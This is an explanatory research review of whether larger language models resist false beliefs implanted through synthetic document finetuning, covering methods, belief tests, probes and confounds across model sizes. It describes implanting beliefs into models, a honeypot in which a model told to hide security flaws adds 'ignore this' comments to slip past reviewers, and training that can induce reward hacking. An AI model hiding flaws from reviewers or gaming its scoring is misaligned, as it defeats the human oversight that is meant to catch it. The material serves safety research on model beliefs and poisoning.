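# Whether larger language models reject implausible implanted facts more readily than smaller ones

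## How a false fact is implanted, and what it means for a model to reject it

An implanted fact is a false claim that someone deliberately puts into a language model, usually by training the model further on text that treats the claim as true. One can also edit the model's internal numbers directly or write the claim into the instructions that precede a conversation. Afterwards the model may give the false answer when asked, use it in calculations and defend it in an argument. Sometimes it does none of this, especially when the claim contradicts something basic such as the law of gravity. Larger models generally know more than smaller ones, but whether they reject false claims more readily, as this would suggest, depends partly on how the claim is implanted and partly on what counts as rejecting it.

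Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, set out the method that most of this research now uses. They worked mainly at the AI company Anthropic, and their motive was safety. Researchers who study misbehaviour in AI systems sometimes build a flawed model on purpose, and may need it to hold particular beliefs about its own situation. A developer might also want to replace dangerous knowledge with a false version. Wang and colleagues tried this with topics such as making ricin and methamphetamine, and when they bypassed the model's refusals, it almost always produced the false instructions. A third use is the honeypot, a false belief chosen so that a model with bad aims will reveal them by acting on it.

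Implanted beliefs can also change a model's behavior less directly. *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, by Hu, Wright and colleagues, reports preliminary experiments with documents that discuss whether Anthropic's Claude models game the scoring of their tasks, but show no examples of it. Training on these documents could make a model game its scoring more or less often. People with malicious aims could use the same method, and Anthropic, with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, has studied attackers who slip documents into a model's training data. If larger models reject false claims, the method would fail as an attack, but also as a safety tool on the systems where it matters most.

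### From a claim to forty thousand documents

A language model's behaviour depends on its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta used in many of these experiments, has about 70 billion. In pretraining, the developer feeds the model a very large amount of text and adjusts the parameters so that it gets better at predicting the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Nearly all of the model's knowledge about cakes or gravity comes from this stage. Finetuning is further training on a much smaller set of chosen text, for instance to turn a text predictor into an assistant that answers questions. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a form of finetuning that uses fewer computing resources. It leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of extra ones, whose effect is added to that of the originals.

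Synthetic document finetuning (SDF) is finetuning designed to resemble pretraining. The model trains on thousands of synthetic articles, textbook pages and reports that treat the false claim as accepted fact, rather than on questions paired with wrong answers.

To implant a false fact, such as the claim that cakes bake at 450°F rather than the usual 350°F, researchers first write a universe context, a description several paragraphs long of a world where the claim is true. In the one used in *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025), professional bakers preheat their ovens to 450°F, work with frozen butter and add a quarter of a cup of vanilla extract to the batter. A single sentence would leave a claim's consequences open. For example, a sentence stating a different law of gravity doesn't specify whether the year would still last as long. The universe context can settle such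 questions in advance and can give reasons that make the claim easier to accept. The researchers also write a matching description of the truth, with 350°F and butter at room temperature, because the tests will need both.

A language model then extracts a list of key facts from the universe context. For each fact, it brainstorms types of document that might mention it, such as a cookery textbook or a news article. It turns each type into more specific ideas, such as a chapter on oven settings for apprentice pastry cooks, and writes several documents for each idea. Finally, the model criticises and rewrites every document, removing leftover placeholders like "[Name here]" and passages that give the true temperature instead of the false one.

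Wang and colleagues took most of this procedure from earlier work by Greenblatt and colleagues and by Marks and colleagues, and added the revision step, which at first seemed to improve results dramatically. In June 2025 they published a correction. Because of a bug, the model that wrote the first drafts had not received the universe context, and with the bug fixed, revision helped only modestly. The episode still suggests that the documents work because they are consistent. Slocum and colleagues later varied the apparent credibility of the sources, replacing invented people and institutions with famous ones or removing affiliations, and saw little difference. Making the documents more diverse, with the total held at 40,000, barely changed the model's answers to direct questions but greatly improved its use of the claim in indirect reasoning.

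In the standard recipe of Slocum and colleagues, the model trains once on 40,000 synthetic documents of about 500 tokens each, some 20 million tokens in all, which cost around $80 to generate. They mix in an equal number of ordinary web pages and start each synthetic document with a short tag that the model sees but isn't trained to predict. Without these precautions, the model brings up the implanted fact in unrelated answers. For example, one model trained on a false story about a drug for the nerve disease ALS mentioned the drug when asked about careers in health policy. Fewer documents are often enough, since belief typically appeared with between 2,000 and 10,000. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) follows the same procedure and uses 10,000 for its standard SDF models.

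Prompting takes much less compute than SDF. Slocum and colleagues had a model write twenty sets of instructions for each false fact, made as persuasive as possible, and kept the most effective. The prompted model readily used the claim in its work but often gave it up when challenged. Their attempts to edit the relevant parameters directly did even worse, changing one association without producing a coherent set of beliefs. SDF is therefore a harder test of a model's resistance than either alternative, since a model that drops a claim from its prompt may only have been following instructions.

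### Four grades of implausibility

Slocum and colleagues sorted their 24 false facts into four classes, roughly by how hard they expected it would be to implant each one.

| Class | What stands against the claim | Example |
|---|---|---|
| After-cutoff | Nothing in the training data, which end before the event | President Trump abandoned his April 2025 tariff plan within days |
| Before-cutoff | Reports of a recent event that the model may have read | Kansas voters approved an amendment removing abortion protections in August 2022 (they rejected it) |
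| Subtle | Technical knowledge, once one looks closely | Roman concrete heals its own cracks by absorbing methane from the air |
| Egregious | Basic scientific or historical knowledge | Gravity weakens with the cube of distance |

The borders between the classes are matters of judgement, and the last class is broad. Slocum and colleagues include in it both the claim that 2 + 2 gives different results in different places and the claim that programmers commonly mark code with a comment telling reviewers to skip it. The second claim is false, but believing it would require very few changes to a model's other beliefs. Wang and colleagues had earlier used only three classes, with no subtle one, and counted the discovery of a new dwarf planet in 2024 as egregious. A model could hardly find that claim absurd in the way it might find the claim about 2 + 2 absurd.

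A more important problem for comparisons across sizes is that a claim's class is the same for every model, while its prior plausibility, how likely it looked before anyone implanted it, also depends on the model. A small model that knows almost nothing about Roman concrete has little knowledge that contradicts the methane story. Slocum and colleagues measured prior plausibility in two ways. Before implantation, they asked the model to rate each claim on a ten-point scale, and they recorded the probability it gave to the false answer in a two-option question. The probability better predicted whether implantation would succeed, which is a reason to prefer it to labels when comparing models.

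A model can appear to believe a false fact before it has been trained on it. For the after-cutoff class, the researchers picked newsworthy events, which tend to be surprising, and negated them. Even before this training, the model often already rated the false version, in which the surprising event never happened, as more likely than the true one. A high score in this class may therefore have little to do with the training.

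### Asking the model, and looking inside it

Wang and colleagues say that a model "believes" an implanted fact as shorthand for the model behaving consistently with that fact across a wide range of contexts. They leave open whether language models have beliefs in any fuller sense. Three behavioural tests from their work recur throughout the research.

In Open-Ended Belief, the model answers an ordinary question about the topic, such as what temperature to use for a sponge cake. A second model, given both the true and false accounts, judges which one the answer fits. In MCQ Distinguish, the model chooses between a true option and a false one, so guessing would score about half. In Context Comparison, which Wang and colleagues called Generative Distinguish, the model sees both full accounts and reasons about which is more likely to be true. This is the most demanding of the three tests because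 the model can see that something is in dispute and can reason about it.

The belief rate is the share of scored answers that agree with the implanted fact. In Open-Ended Belief, the researchers discard any answer the judge finds ambiguous. They also leave out refusals. On questions about events after the cutoff, the untouched model declined to answer about half the time and the trained model about a fifth of the time, usually on the grounds that the event fell outside its knowledge. The belief rate therefore excludes hedging and refusals, although a cautious model might well respond to a dubious claim in either way.

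Slocum and colleagues added harder tests of the same kind. Some check whether the claim shows up in tasks that don't mention it, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating what a bakery spends on maintaining its equipment, which depends on how hot the ovens run. Others put the model under pressure by warning it that its recent training contained something false, having a second model argue with it over four turns, or giving it a passage containing the claim and asking what is wrong with it.

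All of these tests rely on what the model writes, whereas a linear probe uses its activations, the numbers the network computes internally while it processes a sentence. The researcher collects activations for statements known to be true or false and fits a simple classifier to separate the two. Wang and colleagues built a probe from 200 pairs of correct and incorrect translations between English and Spanish. It also worked on statements about cities and about which of two numbers is larger, with an average accuracy of 0.95, so it was evidently not specific to translation. When they applied it to the implanted claim and the correct alternative, in most cases it classified the implanted claim as true and the correct one as false.

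### What counts as rejection

In the simplest sense, a model rejects a claim when it never adopts it. For example, after training on forty thousand documents that give a different oven temperature, the model still answers 350°F when asked how hot the oven should be. Open-Ended Belief and MCQ Distinguish detect this directly, provided one compares the trained model with the original.

A model may also use a claim in its work and disown it on inspection. The standard case is gravity. Wang and colleagues trained Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, on documents in which the force between two bodies follows

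F = Gm₁m₂/r³

in place of the correct F = Gm₁m₂/r². Under the false law, doubling the distance cuts the force to an eighth, where the true law would cut it to a quarter. Given a physics problem, the model calculated with the cube. Shown both accounts side by side and asked which was more likely true, it chose the square. The same model, with the same training, believes the claim by one test and rejects it by another. Slocum and colleagues found a similar split in a different model, which solved problems with the inverse-cube law and then identified the law as false when asked to criticise a text that contained it.

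The split also appears outside physics problems. In their honeypot experiment, Wang and colleagues implanted the claim that human reviewers always skip code under an "ignore this" comment, then instructed the model to hide security flaws in its code. The model sometimes added such comments, even though it almost never accepted the claim on Context Comparison. They add that putting the claim in the prompt worked as well, so the experiment is weak evidence for SDF in particular. But it does show that a model can recognise a falsehood and still act on it.

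Context Comparison may not show what the model believed all along, because text in front of a model sways it strongly, whether the text is true or false. When Slocum and colleagues staged a web search, trained models often dropped the implanted fact if the search returned the true account, and models without the implant often adopted the false account if the search returned that, despite having learned the true one. Context Comparison is fairer because it shows both accounts, but it still reminds the model of the correct answer in some detail.

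Finally, a model might assert the claim while its activations mark it as false. The results above from ordinary probes mostly suggest that this doesn't happen, so Slocum and colleagues built a stricter probe. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, and added 20 topics for which they implanted nothing. They trained a probe to tell true from false on 59 of the 60 topics and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each topic. If any single direction in the activations separated implanted falsehoods from everything true, the probe had a good chance of finding it. It detected most of the false facts, missing only some of the more plausible ones.

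The significance of this is debatable, because the synthetic documents contain far more words of surprise than normal web text and the probe may have picked up on that quirk. The implanted true facts were meant to guard against such shortcuts, but Slocum and colleagues still caution that a detectable difference need not mean disbelief. They also warn that, whatever the traces signify, a sufficiently capable model that knew about SDF might use them to work out which of its beliefs to distrust.

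There is also no independent way to confirm that a model believes an implanted fact. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that checking for a belief after SDF takes essentially the same methods as checking for one in any other model. The same doubts apply, including that the model may be playing a role or may believe the claim only in some contexts. "Larger models resist better" therefore covers several hypotheses. For example, a larger model could accept a false claim as readily as a small one but reject it more quickly when someone presents the alternative. An experiment that used only open questions would miss this difference.

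### Size, capability and two expectations

Model size here means the number of parameters. Mixture-of-experts models use only a fraction of their parameters on any one token, so they have both a total and a smaller active count. Capability is what a model knows and can do, as measured by tests. It rises with size, but it also depends on the training method and the quantity and quality of the training data, so a newer small model can outperform an older large one. Wang and colleagues compared three Claude models in order of capability, but Anthropic does not publish their parameter counts, so comparing size alone required a separate set of models with the same architecture and training data.

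One of two competing expectations about model size is the shielding view, that a larger model's knowledge contradicts the implanted fact and so protects the model against it. Wang and colleagues allow for this, warning that more advanced models might recover the truth through introspection, familiarity with the technique or a more robust understanding of the world.

On the integration view, a larger model's knowledge and learning ability help it absorb the implanted fact and connect it to other things. Slocum and colleagues lean towards this view and suggest that larger models generalise better from small amounts of finetuning data.

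## Experiments that implant the same facts in models of different sizes

Researchers can test the shielding and integration views by training several models from one family on the same documents about a false claim, then asking them all the same questions. The belief rate should fall as model size increases if a model's knowledge protects it from the claim (the shielding view), and rise if knowledge and learning ability help the model absorb it (the integration view). A similar rate at every size would mean that neither effect is strong or that they cancel out.

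Two studies from 2025 contain five comparisons of roughly this kind. Slocum and colleagues made two, one with open models and one with the GPT-4.1 series, and Wang and colleagues made the other three. None of the five showed an overall fall in belief as model size increased.

| Models compared | What varies | Implanted facts | Reported trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, Gemma 3, Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3 | Size, from 1 to 72 billion parameters | Two egregious, two subtle, two before-cutoff | Flat on Open-Ended Belief; rising on MCQ Distinguish and Context Comparison |
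| GPT-4.1 nano, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 | Version within one series | Egregious, subtle and before-cutoff | Strongest belief in the full model |
| Claude 3 Haiku, 3.5 Haiku and 3.5 Sonnet | Capability | Egregious only | Roughly constant |
| OpenAI's GPT models | Capability | Egregious only | Flat or rising on MCQ Distinguish and Context Comparison |
| Models with the same architecture and training text | Scale alone | Egregious only | Flat or rising on MCQ Distinguish and Context Comparison |

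### Six facts in models from 1B to 72B

The comparison of open models is the most direct because their developers publish parameter counts. Slocum and colleagues used SDF to implant six facts in models from Meta's Llama 3, Google's Gemma 3, and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3 families. Their chart groups the models into three bands of around 1 billion, around 8 billion, and 27 billion or more parameters.

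The experiment used two facts each from the egregious, subtle and before-cutoff classes. Omitting the after-cutoff class matters little for this question, because a model's knowledge can hardly help it reject a claim about events after its training data ends.

The six facts were probably the ones used in other experiments in the same paper. Two of those are egregious, the claims about oven temperature and code comments, and the other four concern Roman concrete, the Antarctic, the Kansas abortion vote and the ALS drug Relyvrio. If so, the two egregious facts are among the milder ones in their class. A hotter oven contradicts some of what a model knows about cooking, whereas an inverse-cube law of gravity contradicts much of what it knows about orbits. Larger models might resist claims like the gravity one better than smaller models do, and an experiment limited to the milder claims wouldn't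 show it.

On Open-Ended Belief, scores were close to the maximum and roughly flat across model sizes. They had almost no room to rise, so this test couldn't have shown that larger models believe the claims more strongly. But a 70B model that rejected the claims would have scored visibly lower than the 1B model in the same family.

MCQ Distinguish gives a model two options, the true answer and the false one it was trained on, so the model only has to recognise the true answer, not recall it. Larger models should be better at this before the training, but after it they chose the false answer more often than smaller models did.

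Belief also rose with model size in Context Comparison, and this result counts most against the shielding view. A model weighing the two accounts of cake baking is prompted to use any relevant knowledge it has retained from cookery books and recipe sites, and a larger model has presumably retained more.

The result is also evidence against a weaker form of the shielding view, in which larger models accept a false claim readily but drop it sooner when shown the true account. The larger models chose the false account more often than the smaller ones, although some of the difference may only reflect small models' difficulty in following two long texts.

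Slocum and colleagues describe the overall trends but do not list belief rates for each model, and their chart combines the three classes of fact. The combined average could hide greater resistance to the least plausible claims in larger models. For example, if belief in the two egregious facts fell by 20 percentage points from the smallest model to the largest, while belief in the other four rose by 15, the average would still rise by about 3 points.

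The three size bands also give only a coarse picture of how belief changes with size. Gemma 3 stops at 27 billion parameters, so its largest model falls in the same band as a 72-billion-parameter model from another family. If belief within a family peaked at around 30 billion parameters and then declined slightly, a comparison at 1, 8 and 70 billion could easily fail to show it.

Slocum and colleagues refined their method by trial and error on Llama 3 70B, which then showed the highest belief in the implanted facts of the open models. They say they can't tell whether this model is unusually receptive or whether they had fitted the method to it. The trend across sizes is uncertain for the same reason, since a method refined on a large model may suit large models in general.

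The method's success probably doesn't depend on a peculiarity of Llama 3 70B, because belief in the implanted facts also held steady or rose with size in model families that the researchers hadn't used to develop it. Models of similar size usually had similar scores across families, except that Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 without reasoning scored about 20% lower on MCQ Distinguish and Context Comparison.

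To save computing power, Slocum and colleagues ran their stricter probe on a model of only 8 billion parameters, citing the size comparison as evidence that belief is at least as deep in larger models. But that comparison did not measure activations. A larger model could give the same false answers as a small one and still represent the truth more clearly in its activations. Testing this would require running the same probe on implanted facts across a range of model sizes, which neither study did.

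### Reasoning before the answer

Knowledge can protect a model from believing a false claim only if the model uses that knowledge. Slocum and colleagues suggest that models don't question their beliefs by default when they answer a query. If so, a more intelligent model may believe a false claim just as much as a less intelligent one. This is one reason to include Qwen 3, which has a reasoning mode that users can switch on or off. With the mode on, the model writes out its thinking before it answers, so it has a chance to notice that the claim conflicts with other things it knows.

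Belief was flat or rose with model size both with and without reasoning. The researchers list Qwen 3 without reasoning, but not with it, among the cases with lower scores. If reasoning had helped the model recover the truth, one would expect the lower scores to appear with reasoning on.

A separate experiment pushed this further in a single model, Qwen3-32B, again with two egregious, two subtle and two before-cutoff facts. The researchers varied the amount of thinking in four ways:

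- They asked for 0, 2, 10 or 30 steps of thought.
- They asked for increasingly rigorous analysis from first principles.
- They told the model to think for anything from five seconds to a full working day.
- They enforced an exact budget of tokens, cutting off long reasoning and preventing the model from ending it early.

In every case they also told the model to think critically about how reliable its knowledge was and whether that knowledge contradicted other known facts. They stopped at about 1,200 tokens because the model repeated itself beyond that.

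More thinking had almost no effect on Open-Ended Belief in any of the three classes, and it did little to reduce belief on Context Comparison. One answer about cakes included the common advice of 350°F but still settled on 450°F. The model evidently still had access to the true figure but produced arguments for rejecting it.

Within a single chain of reasoning, the model switched between the false and true versions of a fact in at most about 10% of cases. It usually switched from false to true on egregious facts and from true to false on more plausible ones. Extra reasoning therefore recovered some knowledge where the claim was least plausible, but very rarely.

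Slocum and colleagues suggest two possible explanations for this. Developers may simply not have trained models to use their reasoning to examine what they already believe, though they might in future. Or questioning firmly held factual beliefs may be a niche skill that helps with few tasks, so training may never favour it strongly. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right. Because it tested only one model size, it also doesn't show whether a larger model would use the same amount of reasoning more effectively.

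### The GPT-4.1 series

The most capable models that Slocum and colleagues tested belong to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 series, which comes in nano, mini and full versions. OpenAI doesn't publish their parameter counts, so the comparison can rank the models by size and capability but can't show how much larger one is than another.

It also required training on synthetic chats, because OpenAI's finetuning service works with conversations and offers no way to continue pretraining on raw documents. The researchers generated the chats much as they generated documents, except that the language model wrote a user's question and an assistant's reply. In one example, a user who is designing a course for apprentice chefs asks for authoritative sources on baking temperatures. The assistant replies that 450°F is the established professional standard and lists textbooks to support this.

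All three models showed strong belief in the implanted facts, and the full GPT-4.1 showed the strongest. The researchers reported egregious, subtle and before-cutoff facts separately. They also supplemented the three tests from the open-model comparison with the warning about false training, the search for an error in a passage, and questions about indirect consequences. These additions give a knowledgeable model more opportunities to reject the claim than ordinary questions do. Overall, belief still tended to increase with model size.

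Training on chats makes some of this evidence harder to interpret. A model trained on thousands of conversations in which an assistant recommends 450°F has practised almost exactly the answer that Open-Ended Belief tests for, so a high score is weaker evidence of belief than it would be after training on textbook pages and news articles. Practice is a less convincing explanation for results on the harder tests, such as finding the error in a passage, because their questions differ in form from the training conversations.

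The chats may also have been a weak way to implant the claims. In a separate comparison, Slocum and colleagues found that synthetic chats worked as well as documents when the model trained on both sides of the conversation, but less well when it trained only on the assistant's replies. According to Wang and colleagues, OpenAI's service permits training only on the replies. The GPT-4.1 models therefore probably received the less effective version, and the largest of them still showed the strongest belief.

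### Egregious facts on their own

Wang and colleagues had looked for an effect of capability six months earlier. They implanted only egregious facts: the claims about cakes, gravity and arithmetic, and the invented dwarf planet. This complements the design used on the open models, because there are no plausible facts to raise the average and hide growing resistance to implausible ones.

The researchers first tested Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Haiku and the upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Overall belief in the implanted facts stayed roughly constant across the three, which gave the researchers "tentative hope" that the trend would continue. The two Haiku models belong to the same tier in successive generations, so the improvement from one to the other may be due as much to better training as to size.

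The comparison of models that differ only in scale comes closest of the five to isolating the effect of size, but it is also among the most briefly reported. Wang and colleagues describe it in a chart caption, where they say that the curves for MCQ Distinguish and Context Comparison were flat or increasing in every family.

How to interpret a flat curve depends on the level of belief. In the same study, belief on Context Comparison fell steadily as the claims became less plausible, and Claude 3.5 Haiku already picked the correct law of gravity when it saw both accounts. If a smaller model rejects a claim nearly every time on this test, a larger one can't reject it much more often. A flat curve near zero could therefore mean that models of every size reliably reject implausible claims once they see the alternative, and it wouldn't support the idea that larger models absorb absurd claims more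 easily.

MCQ Distinguish is more informative for these facts. Wang and colleagues found that trained models tended to choose the false option over the true one in every class of fact, including the egregious one. Belief on this test could therefore have fallen as models grew, but it didn't. The facts implanted in the open models were more plausible on average, and Context Comparison scores rose with model size, so those scores were not stuck near zero.

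The comparison across OpenAI's GPT models adds less evidence on whether general knowledge protects a model from implausible claims, because GPT-4o-mini lost some of that knowledge during training. OpenAI's training service was designed for conversations, so Wang and colleagues made each document the assistant's reply to a user message containing only a short tag. This implanted the claims more strongly but did more damage to the models' other abilities. GPT-4o-mini's scores on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning fell sharply, while those of Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B barely changed.

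### Sizes and generations outside these comparisons

The models with published sizes in the two studies range from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. Some of the Claude and GPT models may be larger, but without their parameter counts, they can't be used to test whether the trend continues beyond that range. The Claude comparison also excludes Opus, Anthropic's largest tier at the time.

The open models are from the Llama 3, Gemma 3, Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3 generations. The closed models are from Claude 3 and 3.5, GPT-4.1 and other GPT models available by April 2025. Both studies appeared in 2025, so neither covers a model released in 2026. Despite the favourable trend, Slocum and colleagues say it is uncertain how well the method will work on increasingly capable models.

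Even if the trend were smooth up to 72 billion parameters, it might not hold for newer models. A model might become more resistant to implanted facts because it had learned to check its beliefs while reasoning, and a developer could train that habit into a model of any size. A change caused by a new training method could not be predicted from comparisons of older models.

Neither study reports separate results for each egregious fact across several known model sizes. The comparison with published sizes used only two egregious facts, probably the cake and code-comment claims, and reported them together with four more plausible ones. The comparisons that included gravity and arithmetic used models whose sizes are mostly unknown, and reported only the general direction of the result. Testing the shielding view where it is most likely to hold would require implanting claims like these in a single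 model family at several known sizes and reporting each fact separately, alongside the untrained models' answers.

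## What else changes when model size changes

Besides being larger, a model with 70 billion parameters handles test questions better than one with 1 billion, and its developer may have trained it on several times as much text or by a different method. These differences could make belief in an implanted fact appear to rise or fall with size even if size had no effect. They matter most for interpreting the comparison of open models by Slocum and colleagues, where belief stayed flat across sizes on Open-Ended Belief but rose with size on MCQ Distinguish and Context Comparison.

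### Small models may fail the test itself

A model that can't handle the two-option format of MCQ Distinguish will score about half, whatever it believes. Suppose a small model guesses on 40% of the questions and picks the implanted answer 80% of the time on the rest. Its score is

0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.68

A larger model that believes the claim as strongly as the smaller one but never guesses scores 0.80, so the belief rate appears to rise by 12 percentage points with size.

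More generally, if a model guesses on a share g of the questions and shows belief b on the rest, its score is g/2 + (1 − g)b. Guessing pulls scores towards 50%, so it makes small models look more resistant than they are when b is above half, and less resistant when b is below half. With a true belief of 20%, a small model that guesses on 40% of the questions would score 32% and a larger one that doesn't guess would score 20%, which would look like evidence for the shielding view. This could matter for claims like the inverse-cube law of gravity, which a model may reject once it sees the correct version.

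Some of the smallest models may well guess this often. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) includes tests that Alibaba's Qwen Team ran on several rival models. Before any chat training, Gemma 3 1B scored 26% on MMLU, a four-option exam in academic and professional subjects where guessing scores 25%. The smaller Qwen3-0.6B scored 53%. A model can fail MMLU because it lacks the knowledge, whereas SDF supplies the knowledge that MCQ Distinguish tests. Even so, if a model performs at chance on an ordinary multiple-choice exam, its choice between 350°F and 450°F is weak evidence of what it believes.

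Context Comparison has a similar weakness, since the model must follow two accounts of several paragraphs each. Slocum and colleagues separately tried rewriting the training documents in layman's terms, and belief fell on some tests, particularly this one, where the accounts use highly technical language. If unfamiliar wording can lower the score of their standard 70B model, it could presumably lower a 1B model's score further.

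Guessing would produce roughly the published pattern. Scores rose with model size on the two tests that offer a choice of answers but stayed flat on Open-Ended Belief, which has no options to guess between. This isn't conclusive, because Open-Ended Belief scores were near the maximum and had little room to rise. The results fit equal belief at every size about as well as they fit stronger belief in larger models.

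Slocum and colleagues don't describe any correction for guessing in their size comparison. A simple correction would be to ask every question twice, with the options in opposite order. A model that answers by content gives the same answer both times, while one that picks at random gives different answers about half the time. Doubling the share of pairs with different answers therefore estimates g, the share of questions on which the model guesses.

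A better control would use true facts, like those that Slocum and colleagues implanted for their stricter probe. Researchers would implant such facts in models of every size, choosing ones too obscure for any of the models to know already. Each model's score on these facts would measure how well it learns from synthetic documents and reports what it learned. A gap between its scores on true and false facts would then be better evidence of resistance than its score on false facts alone.

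### One average for six facts

The chart for the open models averages all six facts, so opposite trends can cancel out. If belief in the two egregious facts fell from 0.6 in a small model to 0.4 in a large one, while belief in the four plausible facts rose from 0.8 to 0.9, the average would stay at 0.73. There are twice as many plausible facts as egregious ones, so a rise half as large cancels the fall.

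A high average limits how low the scores for individual facts can be. If the largest models averaged 0.95 on Open-Ended Belief, the two egregious facts would have to average at least 0.85, even with perfect scores on the other four. Scores on this test were close to the maximum, so belief in the egregious facts can't have fallen sharply on it. The averages on the other two tests allow larger opposite trends between the egregious facts and the rest.

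Reporting each fact separately would reveal such trends, but with only two egregious facts, a trend might be specific to cakes or code comments. Slocum and colleagues' full list has nine egregious facts, including honeybees that fly at more than 80 miles an hour and a Great Wall of China that continues under the Pacific to California. Implanting all nine in models of every size would show whether larger models resist absurd claims in general more than smaller ones do.

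### A recipe tuned on a large model

Slocum and colleagues developed their method on Llama 3 70B. They typically train with a batch size of eight and LoRA adapters of rank 64. The rank determines how many extra parameters the adapter contains. They give no separate settings for each model size when describing the size comparison, so they presumably kept these settings and the number of documents fixed.

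The same training settings can affect small and large models differently. For a square matrix of parameters with width d, an adapter of rank r adds 2dr parameters to the original d², a proportion of 2r/d. At rank 64, this is 6.4% for a width of 2,000 and 1.6% for a width of 8,000, which are roughly the widths of 1B and 70B Llama models. The small model gets proportionally more new capacity, which could raise its belief in the implanted facts and hide a rise in belief with model size. But training choices that the researchers tuned on a 70B model may suit small models badly and lower their belief, and the direction of the net effect is unknown.

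Poor training settings can look like resistance. When Slocum and colleagues reduced the adapter's rank from 64 to 1, belief was much weaker after one pass through the documents but strong again after ten. Someone who saw only the first result might have concluded that the model was rejecting the claims.

If larger models generalise better from little finetuning data, as Slocum and colleagues suggest, they may learn everything faster, true or false. Comparing models at only one document count can't distinguish this from a difference in resistance. The choice of count matters most for egregious facts. For the code-comment claim, the rate of belief measured by Open-Ended Belief fell from 80% to 50% when the researchers repeated 2,000 documents instead of using 40,000 different ones, for the same number of training steps.

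To separate learning speed from resistance, one could measure each model's belief after training on different numbers of documents. Slocum and colleagues did this with 500, 2,000, 10,000 and 40,000 documents, but not across model sizes. One would first choose the training settings for each size by how well the model learned new true facts, then find how many documents it needed before its belief in a false fact passed 50%. If a larger model needed fewer documents than a small one for true facts but more for false ones, that would be good evidence for shielding.

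Combining studies to cover a wider range of model sizes is also risky because their training recipes differ. For example, the standard SDF models in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* were trained on a quarter as many documents as Slocum and colleagues usually use, so a lower belief rate in one of them could come from the shorter training.

### How developers build a model family

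Comparing models within one family holds more constant than comparing models from different developers, but how much more depends on how the developer built the family. The four families in the open-model comparison differ considerably in this respect. The details below on Qwen and Gemma come from the Qwen3 report, the Gemma Team's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) and the Qwen Team's *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024). Those on Llama come from *Debugging with Open-Source Large Language Models* (2024), Meta's *Llama 3.2* (2024) announcement and model information published by NVIDIA.

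| Family | Pretraining text, in tokens | Other differences between sizes |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 2 trillion for 1B, 4 trillion for 4B, 12 trillion for 12B, 14 trillion for 27B | The 1B model has no image input and a shorter context |
| Qwen 3 | About 36 trillion at every size | Models up to 14B learned from larger ones after pretraining; the 32B model had a longer course of training |
| Llama 3 | Over 15 trillion for 8B and 70B; up to 9 trillion for 1B and 3B | Meta made the 1B and 3B models later, by a different method |
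| Qwen 2.5 | An 18-trillion-token dataset | Seven open sizes, from 0.5B to 72B, in one series |

In the Gemma 3 family, the largest model was trained on seven times as much text as the smallest, so the gap in knowledge between them is probably wider than the difference in parameters alone would produce. If knowledge protects a model from false claims, the extra text should exaggerate any fall in belief with size, so the absence of a fall is somewhat stronger evidence against that view. But if knowledge helps a model absorb false claims, the extra text would exaggerate the rise.

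Google trained all the Gemma 3 models by distillation, in which a model learns to match the probabilities that a teacher model gives to possible next tokens. Distillation could make small models behave more like large ones and so weaken any trend with size, in either direction. Its effect on susceptibility to implanted facts is unknown.

The Qwen 3 models were pretrained on the same amount of text, but their later training differs by size. The 32B model went through four stages, including reinforcement learning (training by reward) on mathematics and on more than 20 kinds of general task. The models of 14B and below were trained to imitate the answers and probabilities of the 32B model and a larger one. Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B therefore differ in both size and training method. Comparing only models from 0.6B to 14B would avoid this problem.

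The Llama models at 1B and 3B date from the Llama 3.2 release of September 2024. Meta made them by pruning a larger model, which means removing part of its network, and then used the outputs of the 8B and 70B models to restore the lost performance. A rise in belief from 1B to 8B could therefore reflect the 1B model's pruning or its smaller amount of training text rather than size. Comparing 8B with 70B isolates size better, provided both models come from the same release. Slocum and colleagues' standard 70B model is Llama 3.3, which Meta released in December 2024, about five months after the Llama 3.1 models at 8B and 70B. Using the two 3.1 models would remove that difference.

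Models in a family can also differ in how recent their knowledge is. *LLMLagBench* (2025) compares the cutoff dates that developers state with estimates from its own tests. Meta states a cutoff of December 2023 for both the 8B and 70B versions of Llama 3.1. The benchmark's estimate for the 8B model is March 2023, but for the 70B model it finds two boundaries, in February and September 2023. An event from the summer of 2023 might therefore be familiar to the larger model and almost unknown to the smaller one. This probably didn't distort the open-model comparison if its before-cutoff facts were the Kansas abortion vote and the approval of Relyvrio, because both date from 2022, before all of these estimates.

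Comparisons across families add another problem. Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 without reasoning, the families with the lower scores, have no models between 32B and 72B, so only Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 remain at the top of the range. A single trend line through all the models would therefore tend to rise at the top even if belief did not change with size within any family. Slocum and colleagues avoid this by comparing larger models with smaller ones in the same family.

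The best control is a model family whose members share an architecture and training text. Wang and colleagues used such models, but only with egregious facts, and reported little detail. Of the four families here, Qwen 2.5 seems the closest substitute.

Outsiders can check almost none of this for the GPT-4.1 series, and the smaller versions may differ from the full one in data, method or both. Training on chats adds uncertainty, because a larger model might learn more than a smaller one from conversations but not from documents. Slocum and colleagues compared the two formats, but not across model sizes. Training one family of open models on both formats would show whether the format changes the trend across sizes.

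### Parameters, knowledge and skill

The shielding view is about knowledge, which parameter count measures only roughly. General capability scores can be even more misleading, as Google's results for Gemma show. The figures are percentages.

| Model | SimpleQA (short factual questions) | MATH (mathematics problems) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 9.2 | 55.6 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 2.2 | 48.0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4.0 | 75.6 |
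| Gemma 3 12B | 6.3 | 83.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 10.0 | 89.0 |

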